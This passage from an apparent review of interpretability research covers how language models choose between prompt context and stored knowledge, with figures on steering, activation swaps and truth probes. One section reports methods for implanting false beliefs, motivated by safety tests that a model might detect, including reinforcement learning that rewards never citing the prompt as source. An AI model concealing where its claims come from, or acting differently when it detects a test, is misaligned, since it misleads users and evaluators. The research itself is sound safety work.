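| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
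| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rose, but most gains outside RGB were small. CK-PLUG, a method that adjusts the output probabilities, did better on LongMemEval in Llama (46.8) and Qwen (44.1). RGB is the closest to the original task, but it has only 100 questions. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer on the other benchmarks may have nothing to do with stored knowledge, since the model may have missed the relevant line of a conversation.

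The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of steering. It defines positive strengths as pushing towards memory, yet all its examples of improved answers on these benchmarks use positive strengths, including for RGB answers that switched from the real fact to the false passage. Lou and colleagues may have reversed the sign for these tests, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The paper also lists Llama's gain on IFEval as 3.0 points in one place and 1.4 in the main results. The evidence for broader transfer is therefore weaker than the evidence on factual conflicts.

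### Control without use

A steering vector can change a model's answer even if the model never normally uses that direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises this objection to steering research in general. A vector that successfully controls behaviour may still mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take. Lou and colleagues accept a version of this objection and describe their vector as a control axis, not a complete mechanism.

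Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested the objection using values that occur naturally in the model. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only how authoritative it sounded. One prompt contains "The grass is definitely purple", and its partner contains "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The model then has to give the colour of grass.

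Stated authority had a large effect. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave the stated colour 90% of the time after high-authority prompts and 14% after low-authority ones. Citing a credible source, evidence or a consensus also raised the rate. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed it by only about one percentage point.

Shih and colleagues found a direction for authority by subtracting the average activations on low-authority prompts from those on high-authority prompts. The claims in these prompts were true, so the difference could not come from a conflict between the claim and the model's stored knowledge. Adding this vector on low-authority prompts raised how often Qwen gave the stated answer from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it on high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. These results are open to the same objection as other steering results.

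They next swapped coordinates between the two prompts in a pair. If $s$ is the authority direction scaled to length 1, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the coordinates of the high- and low-authority prompts along it, the edited low-authority vector is

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s.$$

The researchers gave the high-authority prompt the low coordinate and the low-authority prompt the high one. They left the rest of each vector unchanged, and no coordinate went beyond what the model had produced itself. They made the swap at eight layers because swapping at a single layer had a smaller effect.

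They measured the result by gap closure. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the original rates of stated answers, $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ the rate for low-authority prompts with high coordinates, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ the rate for the reverse swap, then

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}.$$

For example, on questions about what objects are made of, Qwen gave the stated answer 58% of the time after high-authority prompts and 2% after low-authority ones, a gap of 56 points. Suppose, using invented figures, that the swaps raise the low rate to 20% and lower the high rate to 44%. The gap shrinks to 24 points, so the closure is (18 + 14)/56, or 57%. If the swaps had completely exchanged the two rates, the closure would be 200%, so a closure of 57% means that each swap reproduced, on average, a little under 30% of the effect of changing the wording.

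On the colour questions, the closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2 7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. The swap results are better evidence than steering that the models use something along these directions, though they account for only part of the effect of authority. The evidence is strongest in Qwen. With control directions designed to match the models' natural variation, Llama's effect was only 1.2 times that of the best control in one comparison, and OLMo's was barely distinguishable from the controls.

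### Directions that fit one task

The authority directions were much less effective on tasks other than the ones they came from. The table shows the gap closure in Qwen when Shih and colleagues used the direction from one task to swap coordinates on another.

| Questions tested | Direction from colours | Direction from materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 8.5% | 57.4% |

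The coordinate values carried over better than the directions. When Shih and colleagues kept the material direction but inserted values from the colour prompts, closure was 68%. It fell to 8% when they broke the link between the values and the authority of the prompts. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the transfer may depend on little more than whether the value was high or low.

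Shih and colleagues also tried to capture more of the effect by swapping up to four coordinates at each layer. On new colour questions, this raised the closure from 65% with one coordinate to 138% with two and 167% with four. But the additions failed the specificity controls, 99 runs in which they assigned the authority labels at random before choosing the coordinates. The random versions did at least as well as the real one in all 99 runs with two coordinates, and in 66 runs with four. The extra coordinates affect the answer, but the experiment provides no evidence that they represent authority.

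In a test with facts about states and countries, the difference between encoding authority and using it was clearer. A direction taken from one of these topics distinguished high- from low-authority prompts on the other almost perfectly. But swapping coordinates along it at any single layer changed the answers by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the authority in the prompt changed them by 45 to 49 points. Shih and colleagues did not swap coordinates at several layers together, as they had for the colours, so doing that might have a larger effect.

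### Why one vector transfers and another does not

The contrast with Lou and colleagues arises partly because they counted any gain over the unsteered model as success. By that standard, the direction from the material questions also transferred to colours, since its 21% closure was well above the controls.

The prompts also differ. NQ-Swap covers many topics, and averaging over them may cancel the topic-specific parts of the vector, whereas the colour direction came from one kind of question with 12 possible answers. The two vectors may also represent different things. Authority is only one influence on the choice, and a model could encode it differently for colours and materials while still making the choice along a shared direction. Nobody has tested either explanation by swapping natural values along Lou and colleagues' vector.

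Steering can also work because the vector is much larger than the changes that naturally occur in a model's activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations in a Qwen model, and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying the model's own activation from a successful run into the steered layer alone did not work either.

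Lou and colleagues used much smaller edits. The strengths they list for Llama are 1 to 3 times the average difference between clean and conflict prompts. But this difference includes the effect of adding a passage, so it is probably larger than the natural difference between two conflict prompts that lead to different answers.

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts whose context contradicted its stored knowledge. They computed a direction by taking the model's average activations on prompts where it followed the context and subtracting the average on those where it followed its memory. They then trained the model to follow the context more, either by fine-tuning it on examples with conflicts or with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The direction hardly changed, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.98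 between the versions from before and after training.

When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the original model's direction from the DPO-trained model, the trained model gave the stated answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. For the fine-tuned model, the rates were 26.7% and 67.2%. Adding the direction to the original model recovered 35% of the gain from DPO. Because the direction came from the model before training, these results suggest that training strengthened something the model already had. But subtraction is an artificial edit, and it increased the share of outputs that gave neither answer.

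A single direction may also be too simple for questions that need both context and memory. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) describes separate directions for stored and contextual knowledge in Llama-3.1 8B, almost at right angles. With two directions, a model could draw more on both sources at once, as the Eiffel Tower question requires. A vector that increases reliance on context by reducing reliance on memory could make such a question harder to answer.

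Shih, Winnicki and Darve also showed that an edit can change what a model reasons from. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the internal value of the current state without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the edited state 80% to 94% of the time, and when the researchers changed the move, the result changed accordingly. In a comparable test for counterfactual premises, researchers would edit a model's internal value for the location of Paris, then ask about the city's language, its currency and the Eiffel Tower.

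## Activation swaps: how a model keeps hypothetical and real values apart

In most of the steering experiments, the prompt stated one answer and the model's weights supplied the other. A prompt can also state both, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. If things were different, the cup would be green." The model then has to keep the two colours apart and give the one that answers the question. Researchers have swapped small parts of models' activations between such prompts, and the results show in some detail how a model selects between two stated values. However, a cup can be any colour, so these experiments involve almost no stored knowledge.

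### One swap, step by step

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B on items like the one about the cup. Each item gives an object one colour in reality and another in an alternative situation, in random order. The alternatives include hypotheticals, paintings, beliefs, dreams and the past. Neither colour fits the object better, so the models can't rely on word association, which explained much of what Li, Yu and Ettinger saw in GPT-3.

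Both colours remained readable when the prompt mentioned the object again. From Qwen's vector at that mention, a probe identified the real colour 96% of the time and the alternative colour 94% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. To find out what controls the choice between them, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search. Applied to the cup, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the cup prompt and save the vector $h$ at the final mention of the cup.
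2. Run it on a donor prompt that describes only an alternative situation, and save the vector $h_d$ at the same point.
3. Choose a few directions, replace the coordinates of $h$ along them with those of $h_d$, and leave the rest of $h$ unchanged.
4. Let the model continue from the edited vector, and record the probability of "green".
5. Adjust the directions to raise that probability, and repeat over many items. The model's own weights stay fixed.
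6. Test the final directions on new items.

If the columns of the matrix $R$ are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited vector is

$$h' = h + RR^\top(h_d - h).$$

With one direction, this is the swap that Shih and colleagues made with authority values, except that training now determines the direction. The result depends heavily on that direction. If $h$ is (1, 4) and $h_d$ is (5, 2), swapping along (1, 0) gives (5, 4), while swapping along (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.48, 4.64).

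The table shows how often a swap in Qwen produced the alternative colour on new items.

| Directions swapped | Alternative colour given |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction from the difference of averages | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

In Pythia and Falcon3, swapping one learned direction produced the alternative colour 100% of the time, compared with 58% and 70% for a random direction. Because some of the donor's colour leaks through any direction, only the gap above these baselines counts as evidence.

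Steering had worked well on false passages and authority, but it did not work here. Adding the average activation difference between the two situations produced the alternative colour 48% of the time, within the 16% to 58% range that Steele and colleagues got from 20 random directions.

### A value slot and a router

A swap that changes the model's answer from one colour to another could be inserting the new colour or making the model answer for the other situation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, distinguished these possibilities by using donors that mention a different colour. Suppose the prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is", which models usually complete with "red", and the donor states a belief that some other object is green. The model should answer "green" if the swap inserts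 a colour, and "blue" if the swap makes it answer for Anna's belief instead of reality.

Steele and colleagues identified a learned subspace at the last token of the question, which they call a router. When they swapped this subspace, Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 models gave the believed colour every time and never the donor's. A different subspace, at the token for the colour itself, does carry the colour, and they call it the value slot.

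| | Value slot | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The token for the colour | The last token of the question |
| What a swap changes | The colour | Which situation the answer comes from |
| Effect when trained on belief or reality and tested on the other | 87% to 95% of its full effect | At most 28% of its full effect |

The last row shows that the value slot works much the same way for a believed colour as for a real one. The router for belief, however, is nearly separate from the router for reality.

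The evidence doesn't show components as distinct as their names imply. A probe at the colour token could tell with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief or from reality, so that information is present there too, even though the value slot does not use it to select an answer. The model also doesn't seem to store the colours for long. When a prompt described two objects, the other object's colours were almost as readable at the word "cup" as the cup's own, and the small difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model looks the colour up again in the text when it needs it.

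They also ran the different-colour test with paintings, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of answers. They do not report the test for hypotheticals, so the evidence that the swap selects a situation is less direct there.

### One subspace for several kinds of situation

In formal semantics, hypotheticals, beliefs and statements about the past are different kinds of thing because different inferences follow from them. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that they all come from one operation, which sets up a "mental space" where an object can have different properties. To see which account fits language models better, Steele and colleagues trained a subspace of eight directions on one kind of situation and applied it unchanged to the others. They measured the result with a transfer index:

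$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{random}}}{p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of answers that change to the alternative colour. The terms refer to the trained subspace on other kinds of situation, a random subspace of the same size, and the trained subspace on its own kind. For example, if these shares are 83%, 35% and 100%, the index is 48/65, or 0.74.

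| Model | Own kind | Other kinds | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81% to 85% | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | about 92% | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79% to 84% | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was an index of 0.7. All three averages met it, although some runs of Qwen and Falcon3 did not. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well. A subspace trained on the past also worked on statements about the future, where it changed 81% to 90% of answers.

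This is good evidence that the models handle these situations in similar ways, but each item contained only one alternative to reality. The shared subspace might therefore encode only "answer for the situation that isn't real", without marking whether that situation is a hypothetical or a belief. Prompts with two alternatives support this narrower reading. When a prompt gave both what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, each belief had its own router, which had no effect on the other belief. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two different kinds of situation, such as a painting and a hypothetical, would also be separate if both situations appeared in the same prompt.

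The tested models also failed to separate what a character believes from what the character might believe. When a prompt stated both, they often gave the actual belief for both.

### Heads that detect an outdated belief

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a general signal of this sort in attention heads. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner later moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Juniper Lane if she sees the move, but on Elm Avenue if she misses it, because her belief is then out of date.

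Two other tasks have the same structure but don't involve anyone's beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. The other uses Python, where `b = a.copy()` creates a list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name.

Sahin and colleagues copied each head's output at the last token from one prompt into another and measured how far this shifted the logits between the two candidate answers. In some pairs, the belief was out of date in only one prompt, but the right answer was the same in both. In other pairs, only the right answer differed. The heads that mattered for the out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both differed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98. Sahin and colleagues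 call the earlier group divergence heads and the later group retrieval heads, and found the same order in Gemma-2-27B.

The divergence heads had similar effects across beliefs, photographs and code, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90. Steering 22 of these heads with a direction from the photograph task shifted belief answers by 23.2 logits more than random directions did, while the belief task's own direction shifted them by 20.9 logits more. On photographs and code, directions from other tasks had 23% to 68% of the effect of the task's own direction.

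A shift in logits doesn't always change the model's answer. In a separate test, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference in activations between prompts with false and true beliefs, multiplied it by four and added it to the residual stream just before the main retrieval heads. On prompts where Alice's belief was true, these heads then attended more to the old location, but the model answered with that location only 31% of the time. Subtracting the same vector on prompts with a false belief produced the current location only 5% of the time. The signal influences which location the heads attend to, but other parts of the model evidently affect the answer too.

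All three tasks compare an earlier state with a later one, so the heads may detect that something is out of date rather than unreal. Sahin and colleagues did not test hypothetical premises.

### Applying a rule to a swapped value

In the experiments so far, the prompt states the value that the model has to give. Steele and colleagues also ran an experiment that requires an inference. The prompt states a single colour for an object and gives a sorting rule, under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. The model has to give either the colour or the recipient. For a blue cup, the answers are "blue" and "Anna", and for a donor prompt with a red cup, they are "red" and "Ben".

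They trained one subspace so that swapping it changes the reported colour, and another so that swapping it changes the recipient. They then tested each subspace on both questions, using 240 new items.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
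| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 29% | 100% |

After the colour swap, Qwen would report that the blue cup is red but still send it to Anna. The two subspaces were also nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. Pythia could not apply the rule even without a swap, so the test was uninformative for that model.

Steele and colleagues conclude that a model can report one value while reasoning with another. If so, an edit that makes a model repeat a false premise may leave its conclusions unchanged.

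Timing could also explain the result. Steele and colleagues fixed their swaps in Qwen at layer 34 of 36. The model may have worked out the recipient by then, in which case a new colour would arrive too late to change that answer. In Falcon3 they used layer 13 of 22, which left more of the computation to run, and the colour swap changed the recipient about half the time. Repeating the colour swap at different layers would test this, because a swap made early enough should change both answers.

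The experiment also gives the object only one colour, so the model has no competing real value to keep out of its reasoning. The experiment uses one rule, and each figure comes from a single training run.

A second experiment compared values that the prompt states with values the model has to derive. In the hypothetical items, the model had to work out which branch of a conditional applied before it could name the colour. In Qwen2.5-14B, Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated values and another on derived values, then tested each on the other type of item. The table shows how much of its effect each subspace kept.

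| Situation | Trained on stated values, tested on derived | Trained on derived values, tested on stated |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 33% | 86% |
| Belief | 74% | 79% |
| Painting | 64% | 51% |

Stated and derived values therefore share part of their representation. For hypotheticals, though, a subspace found with a repetition test kept only a third of its effect when the model had to infer the value. The gap between the two directions of transfer was absent in Mistral-Small-24B, so it may be specific to Qwen.

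### Whether a condition holds, and which word to say

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked more closely at how models apply a rule from the prompt. Their main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and the prompt followed it with eight examples and a new number. They designed four prompts in which the truth of the condition and the answer word vary separately. The numbers here are illustrative.

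| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 8 | True | Dog |
| New number | Dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 3 | False | Cat |
| Reversed rule | Cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 8 | True | Cat |
| Both changed | Cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 3 | False | Dog |

They copied the last token's whole vector from each of the other prompts into the base run, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 22 from the reversed-rule prompt, whose own answer is "cat", left the base run's answer as "dog". Copying from the prompt with both changes, whose own answer is "dog", almost always produced "cat". The vector at this layer therefore encodes whether the condition is true, and the rest of the model uses the base prompt's rule to turn that into a word. At layer 23, the results reversed,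 and the base run gave the answer of the prompt the vector came from.

Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they found a layer that represented the truth of the condition separately from the answer word. So models compute an abstract intermediate step when they apply a rule from the prompt, at least when the rule doesn't contradict their stored knowledge.

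They then used a form of distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that turns the truth of the condition into an answer. The subspace they found switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" 100% of the time on new items, but at most 1.3% of the time when they changed the answer words to "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked 97% to 100% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were "dog" and "cat". The subspace was therefore specific to those two words and did not represent a general step of choosing an answer. Training on two pairs of words at once did not help it transfer to "fox" and "owl".

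In the sorting rule about Anna and Ben, the subspace trained on the recipient may control only the choice between those two names, without representing a conclusion the model has drawn. Testing it with two new names would help settle this, but Steele and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Can the search find a subspace the model doesn't use?

Distributed alignment search is open to the same objection as steering, since it could find directions that control the answer but that the model doesn't normally use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the search can apply any reversible transformation to a vector before the swap, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. Their swaps had a 100% success rate on the task about Mary and John even in language models with random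 weights, which cannot do the task.

Steele and colleagues reply that their search allows only linear directions at right angles to each other, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof does not apply to linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that linear maps can also mislead. This happens when one direction in the model distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction affects the output. A swap along a direction between the two can then make the difference between the inputs affect the output.

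Suppose a model represents a sentence's subject as a vector of two numbers. The first records gender, which the model never uses to choose a verb. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" has the vector (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1), so both take "is". If we replace the coordinate of "the man" along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with that of "the woman", the vector for "the man" becomes (0, 2), and the model continues with "are". The swap makes it falsely appear that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

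Sutter and colleagues produced this illusion in Pythia-1B. They also found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1 8B, involving the carried 1 in addition. Swapping a learned subspace changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, the result without the carry. But removing the subspace lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the subspace could control the answer even though the model hardly relied on it.

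These experiments used a slightly more flexible map, which produced the illusion more effectively than the standard search did. Sutter and colleagues proved that the standard search can produce it too, but only under stricter conditions. The objection therefore still applies to the swaps by Steele and colleagues, but less strongly.

Steele and colleagues cite transfer between situations as evidence of a real mechanism. Transfer rules out a subspace that fits only one set of prompts, but a spurious link could also transfer if it connected a general signal for "not real" to a general switch between answers.

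Removing the subspace from an ordinary run is a better test because nothing from a donor enters the model. Steele and colleagues did this for the belief and reality routers. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same scores fell from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%. The answers moved towards the colour from the other situation, as expected if the router selects between situations. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

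One of Steele and colleagues' other controls failed. Inserting the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. They attribute this to slightly unnatural donor vectors. The removal results are still strong evidence that these two models use the routers for belief and reality. The evidence is weaker for the subspace shared with hypotheticals and for the two subspaces in the rule experiment, because Steele and colleagues report no removal test for them.

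### From stated colours to stored facts

In these experiments, even the "real" value comes from the prompt, in statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue." The Eiffel Tower question instead depends on a stored fact, and a router that works by looking up one clause or another would have no clause to look up for that fact. Steele and colleagues do not test whether their router can choose between a stated value and a stored one.

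*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It presents a system of AI agents that designs and runs interpretability experiments, and one of the system's studies used prompts in which a stated belief conflicts with a fact. For example, a prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. The model then has to give either the location James believes or the actual one. Models from several families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes gave the fact when the correct answer was the belief, and sometimes the belief when the correct answer was the fact.

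In Pythia-1B, the system found that different attention heads were responsible for answers about what the person believes and answers about the real fact. Switching off one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off a group of later heads lowered accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%.

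A small model can use partly separate heads for a stated belief and a stored fact. But the model can report James's belief by copying "Los Angeles" from the prompt, and these heads may serve the same function as the context and memory heads that Jin and colleagues found. Because the study switched heads off instead of swapping subspaces, it does not show that a router selects between the belief and the fact. It also did not test the model on what else would be true if James were right.

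## Internal signs that a model treats a followed premise as false

A model that answers "London" to the Poland prompt has acted on the premise, but the answer doesn't show whether the model represents the premise as true, because a model can answer a counterfactual question correctly without doing so. It might attribute the claim to the prompt, as in "According to the text, London". It might also give the answer as its own while its activations still mark the claim as false.

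Much of the evidence comes from researchers who are trying to make models hold false beliefs. One use for such beliefs is in safety tests, since a model may behave differently if it detects the test. The researchers need to know whether a model has accepted a false statement or is only going along with it.

### Following a false fact and naming its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in a marked section of the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked questions such as how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. This is an inference test because the model also has to recall how high the Himalayas are.

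A separate language model judged whether each response followed the false fact and whether it named the prompt as the source, including in its written reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger call the share of responses that follow the fact without naming the prompt the belief rate. For the original Qwen3-8B, this rate was close to zero on questions that required using the fact, because the model nearly always named the prompt when it followed the fact. In another test with 80 facts, the model followed the false fact in 30% of responses, but its belief rate was only 8%.

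A model can correctly cite the prompt as its source for a claim when the question is hypothetical. This doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false, since it can also cite a source for a true claim. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked at the model's activations.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's vector as if the remaining layers did nothing to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which first estimates what those layers would do. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to the vector at token $t$ changes the final layer's vector at that token and at each later token $t'$. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix:

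$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \text{ over all prompts and all } t' \ge t,$$

where $L$ is the final layer. The Jacobian lens then decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ in the same way that the logit lens decodes $h_\ell$.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the unembedding vector for "false" is (1, 0), and a middle layer's vector is (0, 3). The logit lens gives "false" a score of zero. But if the later layers add, on average, 0.8 to the first number for every 1 in the second, $J_\ell$ turns (0, 3) into (2.4, 3). The score for "false" is then 2.4, ignoring normalisation.

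Because the matrix averages over many prompts and later tokens, the lens can show words the model is inclined to say at some point, even if not next. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was the top word in several layers. However, the lens lists single tokens without showing how they relate. If "false" and "capital" both appear, the model may or may not represent the claim about the capital as false.

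Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to define a falsity readout. At each layer, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", then averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. The average was 0.534 just after the original model had read a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one. The model had not yet written anything, so it could not have been repeating its own denial.

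### Training on synthetic documents

The most successful way to implant a false fact is synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a version with these steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model generate about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook pages.
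3. Mix them with the same number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tune the model to predict the text.

The long description also gives some details that a one-sentence premise leaves open. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law can specify whether the length of the year would change.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with a persuasive system prompt in Llama 3.3 70B. With either method, the model used false facts in tasks only indirectly related to them. For example, one task for the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. But when a second model argued against the false fact, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

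Fine-tuning requires a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model on documents about many facts, each preceded by its fact in the marked section of the prompt. They trained the model to predict only the document. They included some true facts so that the marking would not become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary exchanges in which the section was empty or irrelevant. They call this method prompt-conditioned training and tested it on facts not used in training.

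On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The last two figures may include responses that mentioned the prompt. For responses that did not, an appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, that rate rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range. In some inference tests, the trained model used false facts it had not been trained on nearly as often as models trained on those facts.

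The falsity readout fell to almost nothing. The table shows the average number of falsity words just after each model had read the fact.

| Model | After a true fact | After a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.007 | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on that false fact | – | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a different false fact | – | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The model was much easier to talk out of a false fact than this near-zero readout might suggest. Sutradhar and Roger asked about a fact, questioned the answer, and then told the model that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model asserted the false fact in 0.6% of these conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact kept asserting it more often.

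The results also depended on the model. After prompt-conditioned training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without mentioning the prompt.

### Training against the measure

To stop the model from naming the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only when it acted as if the false fact were true and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate further, and the model maintained the false fact after both rebuttals in 55% of conversations.

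Sutradhar and Roger warn that this stage trains the model directly on their main measure, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it represents as true. The measure failed badly in one early run, where the model wrote almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

The falsity readout was not part of the reward, but training could have affected it too. The lens measures a model's tendency to produce certain words, and an editing step had removed any doubts about the false facts from the training documents. Training on these documents could make a model less likely to produce "false" while it still encodes the falsehood in some other form. In fact, the readout for false statements outside the marked section of the system prompt also dropped, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Sutradhar and Roger ruled out one simpler explanation by fitting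 a new lens to each trained model, which gave the same results.

### Truth probes in conversations and stories

Truth probes don't depend on particular words. They are classifiers trained to separate true from false statements by their activations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained one on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in and read the vector at "yes" or "no". If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin is

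$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

A negative margin means that false answers score as more factual than true ones.

When a prompt declared "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the first probe's margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe may have been measuring which answer fit the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as factual.

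They then inserted ready-made conversations into the prompt as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science. In another, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

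Explicit stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions barely changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, but its underlying knowledge probably does not change. A premise that begins with "suppose" might work more like a story, and one stated as fact more like a conversation, but the researchers did not test either.

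Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found smaller shifts when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin. They scored statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Falsehoods that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that an aether carries light, scored only 0.05 higher after fine-tuning on answers in the figure's voice, and 0.124 higher after a more intensive form of character training. Lampinen and colleagues used different models, prompts and probes, so it is unclear why the two studies' results differ.

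### What a probe measures

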